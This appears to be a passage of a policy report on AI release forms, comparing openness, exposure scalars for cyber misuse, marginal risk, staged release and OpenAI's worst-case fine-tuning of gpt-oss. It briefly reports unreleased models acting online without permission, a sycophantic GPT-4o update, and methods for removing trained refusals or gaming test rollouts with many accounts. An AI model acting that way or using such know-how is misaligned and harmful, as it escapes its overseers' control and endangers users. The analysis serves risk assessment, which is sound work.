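Neither Claude Fable 5 nor Claude Mythos 5 ranks above the other on the spectrum, because Fable 5 was available to far more people, but the partners who used Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted.

If the seven axes were unrelated and ties never happened, only one pair of releases in 64 could be ranked, because each release would have a (½)⁷, or 1 in 128, chance of being ahead on all seven. In practice the axes are related. A developer that publishes weights hands over more, lets users change more, sees less of how they use the model, and gives up control over how long they use it and whether it can be withdrawn. Publishing weights therefore moves a release along five of the seven axes at once, which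 helps explain why a single line from closed to open often works tolerably well. It works worst for the other two axes, which are who may use the model and how many people do.

Adding the axes up into a single score would let a reader rank any two releases, but it requires deciding how many extra chatbot users count as much as one copy of the weights. That depends on the harm in question, so anyone who uses an exposure scalar, a risk multiplier based on the form of release, has to say which harm it is for.

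Outsiders will often have to write "unknown" in a profile. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers published detailed usage figures for its flagship model. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave some outsiders special access, and to how many. An unknown value can leave a pair of releases unranked even if the other six axes all give the same order.

### A popular chatbot and 50 copies of the weights

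Suppose one developer runs a free chatbot with 300 million users, while another gives its model's weights to 50 approved researchers. The chatbot is more open on two axes, because anyone may use it and far more people do. The research release is more open on the other five. The researchers hold the weights, can change anything in the model and can work unobserved. Even if they promised to delete their copies after a year, the developer can't make sure they do, so it can neither limit how long they have the model nor withdraw it.

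A score of five to two doesn't make the research release more open overall, or more dangerous. If a fault led the model to give dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, the chatbot would harm about 3,000 people, and the research release would probably harm nobody. But one of the 50 research copies would be more useful than the chatbot to someone who wants a version that never refuses. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, as in the earlier calculation for gated weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%.

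Even if the second model leaked, the two releases would have no clear order on the spectrum. Anyone with suitable hardware could then use the second model, but it would probably still have far fewer users than the chatbot. The chatbot's developer should therefore concentrate on rare faults that affect many people, and the other developer should test what its model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

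### Four invented releases compared

The same method works for less extreme cases. Heron is a test of a new model on some of a chatbot's users. Plover is a model that businesses can use and fine-tune through an API. Dunlin is a medical model whose weights went to 12 hospitals, and Avocet is an open-weight model.

Only two of the six possible pairs of these releases can be ranked by openness. Plover is more open than Heron, and Avocet is more open than Dunlin. In each of the other four pairs, the release with downloadable weights gives more freedom to fewer users.

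| Axis | Heron | Plover | Dunlin | Avocet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer hand over? | Answers | Answers and output probabilities | Weights | Weights and fine-tuning code |
| Who may use the model? | Users picked at random | Any paying business, and its customers | Staff at 12 approved hospitals | Anyone |
| How many people do use it? | 2 million | 10 million | 3,000 | About 50,000, estimated from downloads |
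| For how long? | Two weeks | Until the developer retires it, with six months' notice | One year under the contract, though copies may survive | Without end |
| What can users change? | Only their own requests | A private copy, by fine-tuning through the API | Everything | Everything |
| What does the developer see? | All requests and answers | All requests, answers and fine-tuning examples | Only what the hospitals report | Nothing, unless it hosts a copy itself |
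| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes, within hours | Yes, but customers' products would stop working | It can demand deletion but cannot check | No |

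## Estimating how the form of release changes risk

An AI model can hurt people through its own faults or by helping someone who sets out to do harm. The form of release affects these two risks differently, so they need separate estimates.

### Faults and misuse

Harm from faults grows with the number of users and with time. If a fault harms a steady share of users each week, then

people harmed = users × weeks × share harmed per week.

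Suppose that each week a chatbot harms one user in a million with wrong medical advice. With 500 million users, that is 500 people a week. A test on 1% of those users would harm about five a week, or about ten in total if it ended after two weeks. Harm also adds up the longer a faulty model stays in use, so OpenAI increased the harm from its sycophantic GPT-4o update by taking about five days to remove it.

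In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) expect bad health advice and help with suicide attempts to follow this pattern. They argue that misuse depends on other conditions, such as whether criminals know what a model can do and how easily they can switch to it.

The risk of serious misuse depends more on who the users are than on how many there are. Giving a million more schoolchildren access to a model adds almost nothing to the risk of a major cyberattack, but giving access to one more criminal gang could add a lot. The number of users matters more for common crimes such as email fraud, because many people commit them and each new fraudster does some more damage.

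### What a 1% test changes

Suppose that 100 of the chatbot's 500 million users would use a new model for a serious crime. A 1% test gives the model to 5 million people. Each of the 100 has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the test includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The test therefore cuts the number of people exposed to faults by 99%, but it will probably still include someone malicious.

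This calculation assumes that the operator picks accounts at random and that each person has only one account and doesn't borrow anyone else's. The assumption of one account per person is the weakest. If each of the 100 opened ten accounts, the chance would rise to more than 99.99%. A single attacker with 69 accounts would have an even chance of getting into the test. Operators can make extra accounts harder to open by asking for a phone number or a payment card.

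An attacker who gets access may still fail, because they may not notice that their account has the new model or may need longer than the test lasts. Suppose each attacker with access has a one in 100 chance of succeeding. After a full release, the chance of at least one successful attack is again about 63%. In the test, each attacker has only a one in 10,000 chance of both being picked and succeeding, which lowers the chance of at least one successful attack to about 1%. If every attacker with access were sure to succeed, the test would only lower that chance from 100% to about 63%. A small test therefore protects much better against attacks that remain difficult even with the model's help than against attacks that the model makes easy.

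Small tests can also miss rare faults. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model may give only safe answers in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million replies, a test with a million replies has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that gives a billion replies a day would produce about 100 such answers daily.

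### Expected harm and the exposure scalar

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put misuse into numbers. AI companies each describe in their own words how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, which makes their rules hard to compare. The paper proposes expected harm, the average harm to be expected in a year, as a common measure. For each type of attack,

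expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, the paper assumes that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for losses of $80 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, offered through a public API, would lead to 16 million more attempts a year, of which 12% would succeed. The extra harm would be 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

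The paper does the same for nine other types of attack and gets a total of $67.9 billion a year. To adjust for the form of release, it multiplies the harm by an exposure scalar:

harm under a given form of release = exposure scalar × harm with a public API.

A public API has a scalar of 1. The other scalars vary across the paper's five tiers of attacker. The table adds up the figures for each tier.

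| Attacks, from least to most skilled | Extra harm a year with a public API | Scalar for open weights | Scalar for an API with extra safety filters | Scalar for a trusted-access API | Scalar for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.40 billion | 2 | 0.60 | 0.001 | About 0 |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 2 | 0.58 | 0.005 | About 0 |
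| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $18.00 billion | 2 | 0.55 | 0.009 | About 0 |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $0.24 billion | 2 | 0.50 | 0.045 | About 0 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or on a national scale | $0.01 billion | 2 | 0.45 | 0.090 | About 0 |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The most skilled attackers add little in this table because the paper assumes that a model like Mythos Preview would not help them much. Their attacks need patience and rare access to the target, which a model can't supply.

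### Five factors behind each scalar

Anterola and colleagues break the scalar down as

exposure scalar = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

Access is the share of would-be attackers who can get hold of the model. Capability is how much of the model's dangerous ability remains available to them under this form of release. Throughput is how much they can use the model, and limits on requests reduce it. Detection failure is the share of misuse that the operator doesn't catch. Leakage covers attackers who bypass the release's restrictions, for example by stealing the weights.

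In an invented example, a vetting scheme admits 2% of would-be attackers. Those attackers get the model's full capability but can send only half as many requests as through a public API, and the operator misses 30% of their misuse. If leakage adds 0.001, the scalar is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.001 = 0.004, or 0.4% of a public API's exposure.

Leakage is an added term rather than a multiplier, so the scalar cannot fall below it. If leakage were 0.02 in this example, the scalar would be at least 2% even with perfect vetting. A developer that vets its customers carefully but secures the weights poorly may therefore gain little from the vetting.

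The scalars for trusted access vary by a factor of 90 because vetting is much better at stopping some attackers than others. The paper assumes that only 1% of low-skill criminals would pass an identity check, but nearly all state hackers would, because they can pose as a legitimate company. If leakage is small, the paper's figures imply that the other three factors together cut exposure to about a tenth for both groups.

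For open weights, the scalar is 2 because users can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The paper doesn't break this figure down, and it probably shouldn't be the same for everyone. A petty fraudster may find an API easier to use than a large model they have to run themselves, while a state agency with its own data centre gains secrecy and freedom from limits.

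The small risk that remains with internal use comes from disloyal staff, break-ins and theft. The formula covers only attackers, so it leaves out incidents like OpenAI's in 2026, when unreleased models acted on the internet without permission.

### The cyber example, form by form

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion a year. They take the figure from the laws of California and New York, which define a catastrophe partly as more than $1 billion of damage. To stay within it, a model like Mythos Preview could have a scalar of at most

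$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015.

Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of a public API's, or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million.

Multiplying each tier's harm by its scalar and adding the results shows which forms would meet the limit. For trusted access, in billions of dollars, the sum is

26.40 × 0.001 + 23.25 × 0.005 + 18.00 × 0.009 + 0.24 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 0.090 ≈ 0.32.

The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The last column uses that range.

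| Form of release | Extra harm a year | Share of public API exposure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | 200% | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | 100% | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| API with extra safety filters | $39.3 billion | 58% | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Trusted-access API | $0.32 billion | 0.5% | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
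| Internal use | Less than $0.01 billion | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

On these figures, extra filters alone would still leave expected harm at about 39 times the permitted level, while trusted access would keep it within the limit. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only to vetted users would multiply expected harm by about 430.

The $1 billion limit is only a rough point of comparison, because the laws refer to damage from a single incident, while most of the paper's total comes from a huge number of small frauds. Such frauds could cost $50 billion in a year without any one of them coming close to the legal definition of a catastrophe.

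### How far to trust the figures

Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative priors, or their own starting guesses, and warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks. The evidence is strongest for the total cost of cybercrime and weakest for the scalars, which aren't based on any measurements. Improving the scalars would require data on how often false identities pass checks, how often jailbreaks work and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts.

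The result for trusted access is therefore fragile, because the total would pass $1 billion if the true scalars were a little more than three times as high. The paper treats its trusted-access figure as a target for auditors, and says internal use is the only form clearly within the limit.

Another problem is that the total depends little on how capable the model is. The paper measures hacking skill with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The paper uses this success rate only for attacks on large firms, so the total for a model at GPT-5.5's level is still $55.9 billion. For a model that never completes the attack, it is $49.9 billion. By this reasoning, even that model would have to stay below about 2% of public API exposure. Claude Opus 4.5, which failed all 15 attempts, would probably have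 been over the limit too, and a limit that nearly every recent model exceeds is not much help in deciding which of them to restrict.

The success rate is uncertain. The paper also calculates it by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack, which gives 8.4% rather than 60%. The lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion, still far above the limit.

The figures also leave out some harm because they include only additional attacks, and AI could help criminals with attacks they would have made anyway. If the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts rose from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion a year in harm. The paper's estimates also start from what human criminals do now, so automated attackers might make far more attempts than it assumes.

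The paper's main estimate leaves out benefits to defenders, which would lower the total. Companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws or to catch fraudulent emails. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defenders prevented half the extra harm in the two least skilled tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. The form of release also affects which defenders get help, and when. A programme such as Project Glasswing, which gives a model to defenders first, might prevent more harm than it causes, but the formula can't show a net benefit because its scalars never fall below zero.

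Partial tests and short releases have no scalars. A simple extension would multiply the share of attackers who get access by the fraction of a year the release lasts. For a two-week test on 1% of users, the scalar would be 0.01 × 2/52, or about 0.0004, and the extra harm about $26 million. But if each attacker opened 100 accounts, 63% of attackers would get access, and the estimate would rise to about $1.7 billion. Even that might be too low, because after the test ends, attackers can keep using the flaws they found.

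The scalars apply only to misuse, and those for cyberattacks may not suit other kinds of misuse. Anterola and colleagues apply the same approach to biological weapons but give no total, because there is too little evidence. A biological attack involves physical steps, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent, and a model's advice helps less with these than with planning.

The formula is most useful for showing what an estimate depends on. Someone who claims that trusted access makes a model safe can use the formula to state how many attackers the vetting must stop. The dollar totals are too uncertain to settle a release decision.

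### Marginal risk

The $67.9 billion is the difference between a world with the new model and a world without AI. A developer also needs to know how much risk a release would add beyond that of the models and tools people already have. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk, using "marginal" to mean "additional" rather than "small".

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work, looks for evidence of what open models add, and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left out part of this analysis. Those studies may still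 be correct, but they did not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

The risk that open release adds can differ sharply between kinds of misuse. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, and anyone could then use the result without special skill. Some of these models ran on a phone, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. The researchers thought it more realistic to act against the versions made for abuse and against the images.

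The finding on software flaws is out of date. It rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. An estimate of marginal risk should include a date, because models and defences keep changing.

A developer can also use marginal risk to choose between two forms of release for the same model. To estimate how much risk publishing the weights would add to an API release, the developer has to check how well the API's safeguards work. If users can easily get around them, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

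Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their method to settle release decisions on its own. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### When similar weights are already public

The cyber figures show how much the choice of baseline, the situation used for comparison, can matter. If attackers can already use a model at GPT-5.5's level through a public API, a public API for a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion − $55.9 billion = $12 billion a year.

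| What attackers can already use | Harm added by a public API | Exposure that would add $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $67.9 billion a year | 1.5% of a public API's |
| A model like GPT-5.5 through a public API | $12 billion a year | 8.3% of a public API's |
| An equally capable open-weight model | Close to zero | No limit |

The last row is the strongest argument for using marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little to stop them, but it deprives researchers and small companies of its benefits. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend the heaviest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing models before publishing it.

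Even then, the added risk may not be zero. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the first model, or may find it harder to use than the second. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker than either one alone. These conditions matter less for skilled attackers, who follow new models closely, than for amateurs, who may use whichever model is famous.

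The argument also doesn't work for faults. If one chatbot already gives dangerous medical advice, a second one with the same fault and 100 million new users will still harm more people.

Percentages can also make a large increase look small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The first would be far worse because heart attacks kill many more people. Marginal risk should therefore be stated as an amount of harm, such as deaths or dollars lost per year.

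### Whether each release excuses the next

Many critics object that judging releases by marginal risk lets total risk grow without limit. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, which then seems to add little risk. Bengio and colleagues note that these additions can amount to a substantial increase in risk even if each looks acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water.

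The cyber figures show how this could happen. Suppose a company's rule allows any release that adds less than $1 billion a year to the harm existing models make possible. A single release that went from GPT-5.5's level to Mythos Preview's would add $12 billion and break the rule. Thirteen smaller releases, each adding about $0.92 billion, would all be allowed and would reach the same level.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about small steps and adds that several developers can raise the risk at once. If ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, the total goes up by about 10%. A commenter gives an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making that AI safe, and the first AI built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is then about 89%, but the third developer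 has added less than three percentage points. Each developer that joins late can truthfully say that it made little difference, even though the total risk is very high.

Competition can make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also had to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions slow the weakening of safeguards, but companies still only have to be more protective than the least careful one. Rivals' safeguards are also hard to assess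 from outside, so a company could lower its own because it misjudged a rival's.

Supporters of marginal risk analysis can reply that it needs a fixed limit on total risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators should set a stable limit before comparing releases. In the example of the 13 small releases, a limit of $5 billion above the level of risk in a chosen starting year would block the sixth release. The report adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers regularly review the combined effect of past releases.

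Stating the baseline also helps. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently say whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A developer could publish both comparisons, the first to show how far total risk has risen and the second to show how much the latest release added.

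The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed limit could hold back the companies that respect it while others carry on with weaker safeguards. The concern is valid, because a company that stops at the limit cannot bring the total risk down if its rivals keep going. That is a reason for governments to set the limit for everyone, but it doesn't lower the total risk. If the total is already too high, a small marginal risk shows only that one company cannot solve the problem alone.

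Until there is a common limit, developers should distinguish between published weights and hosted models when they set a baseline for risk. Weights that are already public will remain available whatever a developer decides, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the existing risk. A rival's hosted model is a much weaker justification for publishing weights, because the rival may later improve its filters or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, while the developer's published weights would remain available.

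## Choosing the tests that come before wider access

Before widening access to a model, a developer has to test how it behaves without the safeguards that its current form of release provides.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the next form of release. "Opening the model to businesses" is too vague, because some businesses may only send requests while others fine-tune a private copy. A release profile supplies the missing detail.
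2. List the safeguards that will stop working there.
3. Test the model without those safeguards, using the tools and time that its new users will have.
4. Decide in advance which result would stop the release. A team that sets the limit after seeing the scores will be tempted to put it just above them.
5. Fix a watching period, including its length, what staff will measure and who can halt the rollout.

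Whether a test is realistic depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang recommends describing that attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. A model may be useless to an amateur with a weekend but still help a funded team with a year. The testing also needs strong containment, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* traces the Hugging Face attack to internal tests of models with reduced safeguards.

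The table applies the procedure to some common moves. The stopping results are examples, and a real one would need a number.

| Move | Safeguards that stop working | Test to add | Result that would stop the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| From staff to a 1% user test | Users who know the model's faults and report them | Long conversations with people in distress, judged by experts | The new model endorses harmful plans more often than the old one |
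| From vetted partners to everyone | Identity checks | Attacks on the filters by hired testers | One jailbreak works for many kinds of dangerous request |
| From chatbot to API | The chatbot's standing instructions and message limits | The model without those instructions, run by a program thousands of times | The model carries out a whole fraud campaign unaided |
| From API to fine-tuning | Trained refusals | A copy fine-tuned on harmful examples that the developer's screening missed | The copy stops refusing and later checks do not catch it |
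| From a hosted release to open weights | Filters, monitoring, account closures, trained refusals and withdrawal | A copy trained to be as dangerous as possible | The copy reaches a level the developer would allow only behind safeguards |

The watching period should be long enough to reveal the rarest fault the developer wants to catch. If a fault appears on average once in N requests, the chance of its appearing at least once in n requests is

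1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when n is about 3N. A one-in-a-million fault therefore takes about three million requests. If 20 partner firms send 50,000 requests a day between them, that is 60 days. A test on 400,000 chatbot users who each send five requests a day gets there in a day and a half.

Someone also has to recognise the fault. If people notice only one case in ten, the partner preview needs 600 days to find it and the user test needs 15. User tests are therefore better at finding rare faults that anyone would notice, while a preview with expert partners may be better at finding faults that look harmless to a layperson.

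### Staged release since GPT-2

A staged release repeats this procedure each time access widens. OpenAI popularized the term in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, a new ability at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for phishing emails, among other things.

OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. A version with 355 million followed in May, along with a collection of texts generated by all four sizes. Researchers could use these texts to study the models' biases and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text. In August, OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters and a report on the project so far. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

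OpenAI (2024) later told the NTIA that it had published the full model after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller ones. This evidence was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not see how people used downloaded copies and could learn only of misuse that somebody noticed and made public. People may also have had less reason to misuse the smaller models, which produced worse text.

OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020. It wanted the revenue, and it thought an API was safer because it could widen access over time and respond to misuse. It later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI points out that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

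The meaning of "staged release" has become looser since then. With GPT-2, each stage made a more capable model permanently public. In a hosted release, each stage usually gives more people access to the same model or adds features such as fine-tuning, and the developer can go back a stage. A company that claims to have staged a release should therefore state what it expanded at each stage and what it checked in between, since a rollout without checks may be gradual only to limit server load.

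### Whether staging adds anything

Staged release is less useful to a developer whose other safeguards are strong. A narrow first release may reveal little if the developer's tests already bring out a model's dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin for error, its filters resist jailbreaks, and its staff monitor both requests and fine-tuning data. Most new models are also only slightly better than those already available, so introducing them gradually makes less difference.

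This argument depends on how good the other precautions are, and one recent case is not encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a model trained for long tasks to a limited group of staff, who saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. If it had released the model straight to the public, customers would have been the first to encounter those failures.

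Small improvements also matter more once models are close to a dangerous level. Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking in September 2026, does not need a person to guide each step of an attack if it has the right tools and access. A modest improvement on a model like that could make a serious attack possible.

Staging is most useful against misuse if the developer holds back the riskiest features as well as limiting the number of users. The developer can launch a model without offering fine-tuning or software that lets the model work alone for hours, or offer these only to customers it can watch closely. Limiting the number of users does less on its own, as the GPT-4o update showed, because a test group helps little if nobody measures the right thing.

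### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, along with a study of how dangerous someone could make them. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers of recent open models had mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though an attacker would modify that version.

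The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They took this attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release these copies.

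For comparison, they used o3, which was one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The expert scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study.

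| Biology test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |

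On these tests, the biology copy beat o3 only on practical know-how, by one point. In the model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss rather than a nearly finished one, o3 scored higher on practical know-how too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

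The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The modified copy scored three points below o3 on professional-level contest problems, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most of the copy's failures had little to do with security knowledge, and included managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

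OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified copies did not reach "High" in either field. The researchers also found that on most biology tests at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they expected releasing gpt-oss to add little risk. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study also casts doubt on reducing biology data as a safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This measure is evidently much weaker than removing the dangerous material altogether.

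### What the study leaves open

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR's main remaining concern is that OpenAI never published the scores that would have classified a model as "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but described the decision as a "holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards.

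On the test of practical know-how, the modified gpt-oss beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' most common answers, so whether it passed depended on which of those scores OpenAI compared it with. METR also notes that o3 had already exceeded the expert score on three of the four biology tests OpenAI had given it. The exception was correcting published procedures, so whether OpenAI rated a model "High" may have depended heavily on that one test.

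In comparing gpt-oss with other open models, the researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous someone could make the others and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. They acknowledge that their training data was small in scale and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is therefore better supported than the conclusion that nobody could bring it to "High".

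OpenAI's study also assumed limits on the attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. Criminals could start from that version without paying for the retraining, but the study left this case out.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. Outside assessors have since gained a larger role at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations work on site to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

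The results are now old, and open models have improved greatly since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small ones might reach "High" if progress continued. A developer today can reuse the method but can't rely on the old results for reassurance.

### Three sets of advice on publishing weights

These worst-case tests are expensive and can miss things, which is a reason to release the model gradually as well. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set limits on acceptable risk and to update their risk assessment before every major decision to proceed. Its list of ways to reduce risk includes staged release and structured access, in which outsiders use a model without holding its weights. A developer following this advice would host a model before making it downloadable.

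A hosted stage shows faults and ordinary misuse while the developer can still respond to them. It shows much less about what people will do once they can retrain the model without being monitored, so it cannot replace a worst-case test.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Most models could still be fully open. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who can use their records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

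The sandbox is the safer half of this proposal, because verified downloads could leak as LLaMA's did.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the model's safeguards or retrained it for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by offering an API while it decides about the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

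The framework gives the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened it more widely, including through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The example shows that a developer can follow this order, but because Z.ai helped write the framework, it is not independent evidence that the checks were strict.

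It is clearer what developers should do in each zone than how they should decide which zone a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh a model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings where it will be used and society's capacity to cope. They want an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* has a similar gap because it leaves the thresholds to future standards. For now, a developer using either scheme has to decide for itself which test results would stop it from widening access.

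### What triggers a review in company policies

Most leading developers have published safety policies that require precautions when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments, nearly all of which cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction. At a lower threshold, a company might limit a model to verified users, and at a higher one, it might not release the model publicly at all, as Anthropic decided with Mythos.

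Such a trigger works only if tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on. In February 2026 Anthropic said that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected clear answers to be even harder to get at the next threshold. A policy therefore has to specify what happens when the result is uncertain. The cautious choice is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, at least before publishing its weights.

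In 2025, Google used another kind of trigger, the label it gave the release, to decide when to publish its technical report on Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI has moved the trigger for safeguards earlier. The main trigger in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May, is deployment, although "Critical" models also need safeguards during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to the "Critical" level for hacking. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

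In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Under the rules OpenAI described in November 2026, a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, the main protection is an isolated environment. Before and during staff use, OpenAI monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, or whether it behaves as intended. At release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

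| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A level of ability | The thresholds in most published safety policies | Tests may not show which side of the line a model is on |
| A release label | Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 | The developer chooses the label |
| A move to a new group of users | OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release | A change within one stage may not count as a move |

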